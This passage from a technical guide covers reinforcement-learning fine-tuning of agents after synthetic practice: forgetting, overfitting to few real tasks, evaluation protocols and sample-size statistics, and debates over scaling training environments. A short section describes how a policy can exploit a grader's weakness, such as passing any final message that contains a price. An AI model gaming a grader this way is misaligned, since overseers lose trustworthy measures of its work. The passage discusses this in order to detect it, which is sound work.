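| BabyAI (88.79) | +1.87 | +0.58 | −0.19 | +0.53 | |

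The average loss was 2 points, and 13 of the 20 changes were smaller than that. Training on TextCraft, for example, lowered the WebShop score only from 86.50 to 86.32. A robot policy trained the same way could easily have lost the first skill altogether.

The exceptions were concentrated in a few environments. TextCraft scores fell in all four of its runs, dropping to 71.63 after SearchQA. ALFWorld dropped to 85.56 after BabyAI, and in that run the model didn't learn BabyAI properly either, scoring 75.59 compared with 88.79 for a model trained on BabyAI alone. The model lost skills more easily when it had never trained on them directly. After ALFWorld it scored 72.91 on BabyAI, but further training on WebShop cut that to 49.65, well below the 67.00 it had scored before any training. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on all five environments in a row, the result was close to training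 on all of them mixed together, but forgetting was more pronounced on ALFWorld and SearchQA along the way.

Reinforcement learning may preserve earlier skills because it trains a model on its own current attempts, called on-policy data. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared it with supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written answers. They trained models on one of three tasks (following instructions, general knowledge, or the number puzzle Countdown) and measured the average drop in score on the other two tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned Countdown by imitating a larger model's correct answers, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle but lost an average of 36.4 on the other tests. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, it gained 60.4 points with no average drop on the other tests.

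Chen, Razin and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation learned less but still forgot little. The age of the data mattered much more. A model trained to imitate its own correct answers forgot a lot when all the answers were collected before training, but little or nothing when it produced new ones at the start of each pass through the data.

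They argue that reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation because it can only make answers more common if the model already produces them, so it changes the model in smaller steps. Imitation raises the probability of the given answer however small that probability was, which can require large changes throughout the network. They illustrated this with bell curves. When the model had one curve for its old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact, while imitation reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. When a single curve had to cover both, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than imitation did, with losses of 0.70 and 0.64.

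On-policy data can't be the full explanation, because the NetHack and Montezuma policies also learned from their own fresh attempts. The single-curve result suggests that the model also needs room to learn new skills without disturbing old ones, and a robotics experiment supports this. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model on simulated manipulation tasks, one after another, with no retention method. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. After learning later tasks, the model had lost an average of only 0.3 points on the earlier ones.

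Removing any of the three ingredients brought forgetting back. Replacing reinforcement learning with imitation led to a loss of 78.7 points, and removing LoRA led to a loss of 40.9. Replacing the large model with a network of 12 million parameters led to a loss of 11.4, which understates the damage, since the small network's average success fell from about 67% to 13%. Hu and colleagues also used the Fisher information from EWC to measure how strongly each update affected parameters that mattered for the old skills. This interference was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. A wider LoRA correction, with about as much freedom as full training, still lost only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues think LoRA helps by stopping a few layers from changing drastically.

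GRPO also has no critic, so the downward spiral can't start. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested how much the lack of a critic helps the agent keep its skills. The answer matters because adding a critic to a language-model agent, as PPO does, may bring the spiral back.

Retention methods can do more harm than good when forgetting is this mild. On the same robot tasks, adding EWC cut final success from 81.2% to 66.1%, because the model could no longer change enough to learn new tasks. On-policy training with LoRA and no retention loss is the sensible starting point for a large pretrained model, provided the developer measures forgetting during the run.

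### Forgetting behind a rising average

A model's average score can rise while it loses the ability to solve particular problems. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found this in language models trained on a fixed set of problems. The updates come from problems that the model solves on only some attempts. The mix of these problems changes as the policy improves, so the training data shift.

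To isolate this effect, researchers saved the successful attempts from a reinforcement-learning run and trained fresh copies of the model to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. In actual reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 11 points, because it gained 28.2 points during training but lost 17.5 of them.

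Their remedy is to replay old successes. At each step the model also imitates a few stored correct answers, with a weight of 0.1, and problems it now seldom solves come up more often. In the mathematics run, the loss from forgetting fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Replay reduced forgetting in seven of the eight combinations they tried. In the eighth, a puzzle that replaces digits with letters, ordinary training stopped improving within 150 steps because the model no longer produced any correct answers on the problems it had forgotten. Replay raised final accuracy on this puzzle from 31.8% to 58.6%.

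They also tried a common alternative, penalising distance from the model's starting point. This preserves only what the starting model could already do. In the two-stage recipe, the penalty should therefore measure distance from the policy saved at the end of the synthetic stage. If it measures distance from the original model, it will push the policy to undo what it learned in simulation.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports catastrophic forgetting when vision-language models learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that even small later updates can erode earlier behaviour such as safety. They suggest training the first policy, before any fine-tuning, so that all nearby policies also earn high reward. This method could suit the end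 of a synthetic stage, but they tested it on safety and mathematics, not on the move from simulated to real tasks.

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest precaution, but *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that training then takes many more steps. The extra steps are a minor problem in a simulator but a major one when each step needs a real attempt.

### Watching for forgetting during a run

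A policy can lose a far-state skill long before any rollout requires it, so the real-task score is a poor way to detect the loss. These checks can detect it earlier.

1. **Test the later stages directly.** Save simulator states from the middle and end of the task before the real stage begins, and start the policy from them at every checkpoint, as Wołczyk and colleagues did with their saved games. On a robot, a person can sometimes set up a far state by hand, for example by placing the part in the gripper.
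2. **Compare each task with its own best result.** Shen and colleagues write $m(q,t)$ for the pass rate on task $q$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m^*(q,t)$ for the best rate so far. The average of $m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)$ over a fixed set of tasks is the unrecovered loss. If it grows while the average score is flat, the policy is forgetting about as fast as it learns.
3. **Check the critic on new data.** After each rollout, add up the discounted rewards that followed each action and subtract the total from the critic's estimate. Scattered errors in both directions are normal, but widespread overestimates are the signature of the downward spiral. Rollouts that stop at a time limit cut off later rewards and make the critic look too optimistic, so the early steps are more reliable.
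4. **Count the tasks with mixed results.** If the share falls because the policy now fails every attempt at tasks it used to solve, on-policy training alone may not recover them.

The second check needs many attempts per task, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose a task's true pass rate stays at 50%. With ten checkpoints and eight attempts at each, the best measured rate will average about 76%, so the task will seem to have lost 26 points. With 64 attempts at each, the false loss is still about 10 points. A developer can estimate this error by testing one unchanged policy ten times and computing its apparent loss.

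Comparing the new policy's actions with the old policy's in stored states is quicker than running full attempts, but it can miss a lost skill, because a few wrong actions are enough to make an attempt fail. In one of Wołczyk and colleagues' arm tests, the policy still gave high probability to many of the old, correct actions after 100,000 steps, although its success rate on one part of the test had fallen to zero.

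A policy's score in simulation can also fall because the policy is adapting to the real system. A policy that learns to handle real friction should do somewhat worse with the simulator's friction, and a retention loss that prevents this will also prevent adaptation. If the score drops on one stage of the task and holds elsewhere, the developer can test that stage on the real system before deciding whether to intervene. If the policy has lost a skill it needs, developers usually return to the last good checkpoint and resume with a smaller policy learning rate or with replay from the damaged stage. If the critic caused the problem, they can train it alone on the new data for a while before updating the policy again.

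## Overfitting to the few real tasks, and how to test for it

A policy can keep every skill it learned in the simulator and still overfit in the real stage. With only a few real tasks to practise on, it can raise its training score by learning behaviour that works only on those tasks. The score would look the same if the policy had learned something useful on other tasks too.

### What a policy can learn instead of the skill

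A web agent fine-tuned on twenty booking tasks from one airline's site could learn at least three behaviors that raise its score there but don't help elsewhere.

| What the policy learned | In the booking example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The solution to a particular task | The right flight is the third in the list | New tasks on the same site |
| A quirk of one environment | The confirm button is always at the bottom right | Tasks on other sites |
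| A weakness of one grader | Any final message that contains a price passes | A second grader, or a person, judging the same attempts |

New bookings on the same site expose only memorised solutions, because the layout and the grader stay the same.

Graders that are too strict also cause problems. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human review of an agent's results on all 165 tasks of a web benchmark, in four set-ups that all used GPT-5.5. The automatic grader had missed 9 to 14 completed tasks per set-up, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. A policy fine-tuned against such a grader could gain several points just by presenting its work in the form the grader accepts, and the same gain would appear on held-out tasks.

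The amount of variety needed to prevent memorising depends on the task. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) trained policies in simulators from a fixed number of random starting conditions, then tested them on 100 new ones. It measured the generalisation gap, which is the average reward from the training starts minus the average from the new ones. When a simulated arm had to throw a ball into a box, five training starts were enough to close the gap. When there were five randomly placed boxes and a number identifying the target, a gap remained even with 100 starts. With a single training start, the policy improved slightly on the new conditions at first, then got worse on them as it adapted to the one it was trained on.

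They tested for memorising by dividing the possible states into three groups and multiplying the reward in some of them by random numbers, which made that part of the reward meaningless. With one training start, the policy learned the meaningless reward. With 100 starts, it couldn't memorise so much noise and learned the true reward, as long as some was left. A developer can easily run a similar test by giving random verdicts on a copy of the real tasks. If the policy's training score climbs about as fast as it does with correct verdicts, a high training score is weak evidence that the policy hasn't just memorised the tasks.

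### When held-out success stalls

In *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, Isele and Cosgun (2017) trained a network to decide, at each step, whether a car stopped at a junction should wait or go. The network trained first in a traffic simulator, then on about one minute of sensor recordings from a real T-junction in California. Roughly 20 cars drove past during that minute, and an observer in the recording car marked the moments when a left turn was safe. Each attempt began at a random point in the recording, so one minute supplied many attempts.

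The network passed 90% success on that recording in about half the training steps that a network without simulator practice needed. On a second recording from the same junction, its success levelled off at about 80%. Isele and Cosgun suspected overfitting, which they had expected because the same few cars kept reappearing. When they put the fine-tuned network back into a simulated left turn, it consistently ran out of time. The results are preliminary, and the test was mild because both recordings came from one junction. A recording from a different junction would probably have widened the gap.

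A gap between the training and held-out scores doesn't prove harm on its own, because the held-out tasks may be harder. Measuring both scores before the real stage begins gives a baseline. Suppose a policy goes from 20% to 90% on the training tasks and from 15% to 60% on the held-out ones. The final gap is 30 points, but the policy has gained 45 points on tasks it never practised. The warning sign is a held-out score that stays near 15%, or rises and then falls, while the training score keeps climbing.

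### One training example and a general gain

Although a minute of driving leads to overfitting, training on a single mathematics problem can improve a model's performance on many others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a great deal of mathematics, on one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on 1,209 problems.

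The model did overfit to its one training problem. With either of the two best examples, it was solving that problem nearly every time before the hundredth update, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand updates. Late in training, its solutions to the training problem became a jumble of several languages that still contained the correct calculation. Its answers to the test problems stayed readable, and its MATH500 score was still 74%.

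The explanation depends on whether the example taught the model something or drew out an ability it already had. One of the best training examples asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the last, which is a cube root. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, about 58% of the time. It gave the dataset's answer, 12.8, about 6% of the time. So the training taught it a small error on this problem while making it much better at mathematics in general.

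The subject of the example also mattered less than one would expect. The model scored 66.1% on the number-theory questions in MATH500 after training on a single number-theory problem, and 82.3% after training on a single precalculus problem.

Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. Before training, it ended about 40% of its MATH500 answers in repeated text, which can leave no final answer to grade. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the grader could read, right or wrong, the score rose to 65.4%. That rise was about four-fifths of the gain from training on the sail problem with a reward for the right answer, which took the score to 72.8%. Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that seldom repeats itself, gained far less, going from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and only to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems.

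Two other results support the same conclusion. Without any training, adding the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself to the prompt raised a 7-billion-parameter version's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem instead raised it to 79.2%. And when Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced 60% of the answers in the larger set with wrong ones, the average score over the six benchmarks was 34.6%, almost as high as the 35.9% with correct answers. If the model had been learning mathematics from the answers, its score would have dropped much more.

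Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reached a similar view by a different method. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a large set of mathematics problems, which raised its success rate on 120 AIME contest problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, using the trained model's next word only where the two models' preferred words differed, at about 4% of positions. This gave a success rate of 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

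The untrained model could carry out most of a solution, but it needed the trained model's word choices at a few important points. With its own most likely word at those points, after the same opening, it succeeded only 14.7% of the time.

The choice of example affects more than whether the model finishes its answers. When Wang, Yang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its cube root, the average over the six benchmarks fell from 35.0% to 30.0%, barely above the 28.7% from rewarding readable answers on the larger set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem designed to combine several disciplines worked better than naturally occurring ones.

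For the two-stage recipe, this is reassuring only when the policy already has the skill but uses it unreliably. A few real tasks may then be enough to make it reliable, even if the policy memorises them. But hard real tasks often require something the policy can't yet do. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried training on single problems, one of which was so difficult that the model almost never solved it. Training on that problem left MATH500 accuracy at 45.0%, well below the result of rewarding readable answers.

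The method also needs far more attempts than are feasible on a real task. Each update used 1,024 attempts at the one problem, so the model had made about 1.4 million attempts before its solutions to the sail problem became nonsensical. A robot taking ten seconds per attempt would need more than five months to make that many. The researchers also started with more than one problem, since they ranked the 1,209 candidates by first training on all of them. In their main comparisons, they reported the checkpoints that scored best on the test benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the results.

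Before fine-tuning, a developer can let the policy attempt each real training task many times to check whether it lacks a skill or only reliability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' untrained model succeeded in 10% of its attempts at AIME problems, but it solved 30% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. If the policy sometimes solves a task, it only needs to become more reliable, and a few examples may be enough. If 64 attempts at a task all fail, the policy probably lacks a skill, and the developer can choose between more synthetic practice and easier versions of the task.

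### Training on variants of a single target

Sometimes the developer needs to solve one particular hard task, so fitting that task is the aim. The best-known example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its two-stage training.

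For the general stage, a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong. The final version of the translator got 60% right on the first try in a test on 50 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the result either way. AlphaProof mostly chose problems that it had not yet tried enough or solved only some of the time, and it nearly stopped practising the ones it had mastered.

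When a target problem resisted even a long search, AlphaProof went through a second round of training built around that problem.

1. A language model wrote variants of the target: simpler cases, more general statements, useful intermediate results and analogous problems. A program added more by systematically changing the target's assumptions and conclusion.
2. The most promising variants became the starting point for further variants, for up to 15 rounds. After removing duplicates and statements that Lean could not read, this gave hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.
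3. A copy of the trained system practised on the variants and the target together, until it proved the target or used up its allowance of computing.

The system learned only from successful proofs and disproofs, so it would have learned nothing from training on the target alone. The variants supply successes near the target, as easy synthetic tasks do for a policy that always fails at the real ones.

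The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the average computing time per problem on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The IMO set has 258 past problems, none in geometry, and the Putnam set has 189 problems from an undergraduate contest.

| Method | Computing time per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
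| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Training on variants added about 15 points to the best search result on both sets, but it used 1,000 times as much computing, and the table doesn't include a search with the same budget. Hubert and colleagues report that the solve rate on IMO problems rose from 61.3% to 75.7% in number theory, but only from 13.5% to 20.3% in combinatorics. Generated variants probably help less when the system can't solve the simpler versions either.

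At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after training for two to three days on variants of each one. Together with a second system that solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. At the 2025 IMO, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, a gold-medal score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

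A proof has to work only once, so it doesn't matter whether the specialised copy can prove anything else. The same approach could suit a robot that will assemble one product for a year, trained on thousands of simulated versions of that product's parts. But the robot has to succeed every day, so the developer still needs to test it under fresh conditions, such as new lighting and parts from a later batch. Testing whether the method works on other problems also requires held-out targets, and Hubert and colleagues kept theirs out of the general training.

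### A test protocol

The protocol has six steps, and the first has to come before any other work on the project.

1. Split the real tasks into training tasks, validation tasks for choosing settings and stopping points, and held-out tasks for the final test. Do this before generating any synthetic tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, for example, have DreamGym write new tasks as variations on a set of seed tasks. If a held-out task is among the seeds, the policy will practise on near-copies of it. The same goes for recordings used to train a simulator and for examples in a generator's prompt.
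2. Split by family rather than by individual task. *VisualAgentBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark WebArena-Lite, includes 1,186 training samples that its authors generated from about 40 task prototypes, or about 30 from each. A random split of such a set would put almost identical tasks on both sides. For a robot, a family might be a type of part, and for a web agent, a site.
3. Search the training data for copies of the test tasks. Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed duplicates of two years' AIME problems before training. Hubert and colleagues removed source documents that were too similar to any of their test problems.
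4. Compare the two-stage policy with the three simpler ones in the table below, on the same held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, for every policy in the comparison that involves training.
6. Freeze everything, then run the held-out test once, and have a person check a sample of the verdicts, including some failures. Hubert and colleagues stopped AlphaProof's general training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the 2024 olympiad problems.

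| Comparison policy | Synthetic stage | Real stage | What the two-stage policy's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | No | The gain from the whole recipe |
| Synthetic only | Yes | No | What the real tasks added |
| Real only | No | Yes, with the same budget | What the synthetic practice added |

The real-only policy should get as many real attempts as the two-stage policy benefited from, including recordings used to build the simulator. For language models, another useful test is to train a policy with a reward for any readable answer. If that policy does nearly as well on the held-out tasks, the real stage has mostly taught the model to finish its work in the expected form.

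Picking the checkpoint with the highest held-out score inflates the reported score. If ten equally good checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50%, make one independent attempt at each of 30 tasks, the best of them will score about 64% on average. Zhang, Lu and colleagues avoided this by choosing their checkpoint using problems set aside from the training data.

### How many test tasks it takes

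A success rate $p$, measured with one attempt at each of $n$ tasks, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a policy succeeds on 15 of 30 tasks, its measured success rate is 50% with a margin of 18 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. The formula for this margin is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. A policy that fails all 30 tasks could still have a true success rate of almost 10%, and one that succeeds in all 20 of 20 attempts could have a true rate as low as 86%.

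Repeating each task narrows the interval, but only up to a point. With $m$ attempts at each task, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{m}\right),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true pass rates between tasks, and $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ within each task. If the pass rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, $V$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. On 30 tasks, eight attempts at each then reduce the interval from 18 points to about 12, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at about 10. Extra attempts measure the same 30 tasks more precisely, but it takes extra tasks to learn how the policy does on others.

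Comparing two policies takes even more tasks. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement over a policy that succeeds half the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and one attempt per task. In the middle column, each policy attempts its own set of tasks. In the last column, both policies attempt the same tasks, and on 5% of them the better policy fails and the other succeeds.

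| True improvement | Separate tasks, per policy | Same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 470 |
| 10 points | 390 | 155 |
| 20 points | 93 | 57 |
| 30 points | 39 | 33 |

With 30 separate tasks for each policy, a developer can reliably detect only improvements of about 33 points or more. Testing both policies on the same tasks helps because the comparison can ignore tasks that both solve or both fail. It helps less when the policies disagree on more tasks. Detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 155 tasks if the better policy solves 15% of tasks that the other fails and fails 5% that the other solves, but about 235 if those figures are 20% and 10%.

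When each task has several attempts, a paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two policies. The developer draws a new list of tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and computes the difference on that list from all the attempts at each task. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this with 120 problems and 16 attempts at each. They found that the word choices after the opening "Alright" added 5.2 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.6. Pairing the policies and repeating the attempts let them measure a difference that would have required well over a thousand separate problems with single attempts.

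Many published comparisons provide weaker evidence. WebArena-Lite, a subset of the WebArena benchmark, has only 165 tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also used 165 WebArena tasks in one comparison, in which the agent trained only on real tasks completed 12 and the two-stage agent completed 23. If the two agents had attempted separate tasks, the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large between equally good agents, would be 0.049 by a simple test. It would be about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative and better suited to so few successes.

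The agents attempted the same tasks, so the p-value depends on how many tasks both solved. If the two-stage agent solved all 12 tasks the other agent solved and 11 more, the p-value is 0.001. If it gained 16 tasks and lost 5, the p-value is 0.03, and if the agents had no successes in common, it is about 0.09. Publishing the results for each task would show which p-value is correct. The two-stage agent led in all six WebArena comparisons, which makes a real advantage more likely, but the comparisons used the same test tasks and so are not independent.

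The audit of WebArena-Lite reports a weaker result. After human graders corrected the scores, an agent completed 63 tasks with extra written guidance and 57 without it. Some tasks flipped from failure to success and others from success to failure. Even if the agent had gained only 8 tasks and lost 2, the p-value would be 0.11. The graders had also found 9 to 14 missed successes in each set-up, which is more than the six-task improvement.

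Adding test tasks doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. Three runs of each recipe reduce this to about 8 points, and five runs to about 6. The standard deviation is hard to estimate from so few runs, so the true intervals are somewhat wider.

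A developer with only 20 real tasks can't meet these numbers, but can still use every task for both training and testing. One option is to divide the tasks into five groups of four, then fine-tune five times, each time training on 16 tasks and testing on the four left out. Each task is then tested once, which gives 20 results instead of four. The synthetic stage has to run only once, provided that none of the 20 tasks was used as a seed for the synthetic tasks. The five policies will differ slightly, so the combined score describes the training procedure rather than any one policy. With 20 results, the confidence interval is still about 22 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish a procedure that works from one that fails almost every time.

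## Whether the recipe reaches long real-world work

Most tasks in the experiments so far take a person minutes, such as seating a plug or ordering a burger. Developers also want agents to do work that takes people days, such as moving a company's billing to new software. Real tasks of that length are scarce, slow and hard to grade, so the recipe would be most valuable there if it worked.

Agents have clearly improved at long tasks. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the length of research-engineering tasks that models could manage was doubling every seven months. Researchers disagree about how much further agents can improve by training on many cheap synthetic tasks and a few real ones.

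### The case for scale

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, their start-up that sells training environments, in April 2025 with the aim of automating the whole economy. Two months later they argued for scaling up reinforcement learning in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). Before GPT-3, a 2020 language model, developers had to fine-tune a model for each task. GPT-3 was trained on far more text and could pick up new tasks from a few examples. The founders think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, because models train in a few narrow environments and perform poorly elsewhere. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

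Their estimate of the scale starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them all. A training run with 1,000 times as much computing, about what leading laboratories use for pretraining, would need roughly 6,000 years of such tasks. The founders round this up to 10,000 years because nobody knows how often future runs will repeat each task. That is about a billion five-minute problems, or 11 million eight-hour tasks.

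Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which an agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Grading is objective because the original program provides the correct behaviour, and the internet has plenty of software to copy. Long replication tasks also reward an agent for noticing its own earlier mistakes, which short puzzles rarely do. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take a lot of engineering and that engineers seldom need an exact copy of a program. They also doubt that this training would teach management or planning outside software.

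By August 2025 the same three founders had changed their emphasis, predicting in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) that laboratories would soon prefer fewer, better tasks. They assumed 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task. If a laboratory reuses each task in five training runs, the total is $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task itself makes little sense. A laboratory's own cost is lower than this price, which is what customers pay, but the argument holds at a third of it. The founders expected laboratories to move from procedurally generated tasks to tasks that experts spend months developing.

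The two essays are compatible if most of the 10,000 years comes from long, expensive tasks. But the second essay counts against the usual first stage of the recipe, in which a program generates tasks for a few cents. A company that sells environments gains if laboratories believe either essay.

Erdil does not expect scale to bring full automation soon. Patel, a podcaster who has invested in Mechanize, interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu when the company launched, and the conversation began under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation, as of November 2026, was 2040. Erdil also gave a chance of about 20% that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

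### Steady gains instead of a jump

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt accepts that better environments matter but doubts that they will cause a sudden jump. Others argue that laboratories have trained on poor environments so far, so progress will leap once they get good ones. Greenblatt replies that laboratories were already getting better environments in 2024 and 2025, and that these improvements produced part of the trend people extrapolate. On this view, a smooth trend is made up of many advances, each of which looks enormous to the people working on it.

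Greenblatt counts perhaps two real breaks in the trend in about 20 years, deep learning at scale and possibly the scaling of pretraining that began with GPT-1. That suggests a rate of one per decade, though Greenblatt would also accept one every seven years or one every 20. If breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one within three years is about 26% at the ten-year rate, 35% at the seven-year rate and 14% at the 20-year rate. These figures cover breaks from any cause, so the chance of one caused by better environments is smaller.

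Greenblatt also answers several objections.

- Laboratories may only recently have begun to take environments seriously. In that case the new effort comes out of other work that was probably nearly as useful, so the overall pace changes little.
- AI systems may soon build good environments themselves. Greenblatt expects this help to grow gradually, since models will be useful assistants long before they can do the work alone.
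- Laboratories may be wasting computing on badly run training. Even a fourfold gain in efficiency would be worth only about half a year of progress.

Steady progress would still be fast. Greenblatt extrapolates that within three years AI will complete half of all month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. Spending on environments could also rise a lot. A billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, and the computing to train on one hard software task might cost between $10 and $1,000.

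The argument can't separate the contribution of environments from everything else in the trend. Faster progress wouldn't refute it, because the extra speed could come from AI systems that help with research. For someone using the recipe, the practical disagreement between Greenblatt and Mechanize is whether a threshold exists. If Greenblatt is right, a developer shouldn't expect training on 1,000 environments to make long work possible when training on 900 did not.

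### The case that gains stay local

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 benchmarks of mathematics, code, and knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine to compare 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 2.87 points on the kind of task a model had trained on, but lowered them by 3.19 on other kinds.

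Individual models varied widely around the averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain. The median model gained 1.7 points on familiar kinds of task and lost 2.5 on unfamiliar ones, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

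The 18 models differed in their data and training methods, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions. None improved significantly on the other two domains combined. Training on mathematics did help with code, and training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics, but training on mathematics or code made the model worse at knowledge questions.

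They repeated the mathematics run once with a different algorithm and once with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model gained 6.47 points inside mathematics and 1.41 outside it. In all three runs, the gain inside mathematics exceeded the gain outside by about 5 points. This difference grew during training, then levelled off after about one pass through the data.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that skills transfer between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. Xi and colleagues similarly found that agents gained little in environments they had not trained in. Both results are consistent with the view of Mechanize's founders, who also say that narrow training generalises poorly, which is why they want thousands of environments. The dispute is over whether much broader training would generalise better, and a model trained on one domain can't settle that. Wang, Xu and colleagues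 did find that performance rises with the number of environments, but they tested short tasks.

Another objection is that models trained this way are not close to learning as people do. If they were, Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, they would not need a supply chain of companies building environments to teach them to use a browser or a spreadsheet. Patel has since become much more optimistic, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. But Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful at work because of it. A new employee learns a company's habits within weeks, while a model that needs an environment for each skill can learn only the skills that someone foresaw it would need.

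Long tasks also yield little information per attempt. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, and averages 0.14 bits when the pass rate is 2%. For attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the yield below 0.0001 bits per token. At the 500,000 tokens per attempt that Mechanize's founders projected, that limit would be 50 times lower.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, sees an advantage in the same fact. He spoke in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which 张 summarised in Chinese in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Imitation trains a model to match every token of an example, including thousands that don't matter, while reinforcement learning signals only whether the answer was right. One relevant bit can teach a model more than many irrelevant ones, which makes long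 tasks learnable, but each attempt still takes a lot of compute.

### Training only on synthetic agent tasks

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how far synthetic agent tasks transfer. An AI agent built the environments from categories such as travel planning. For each one, it gathered web data into a database, wrote tools for using the data, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a checking program. It then made the task harder in steps, adding tools when needed. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

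These tasks were synthetic but not easy. On a sample of 50 of them, an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2-Exp, succeeded in 12% of single attempts and GPT-5 in 62%.

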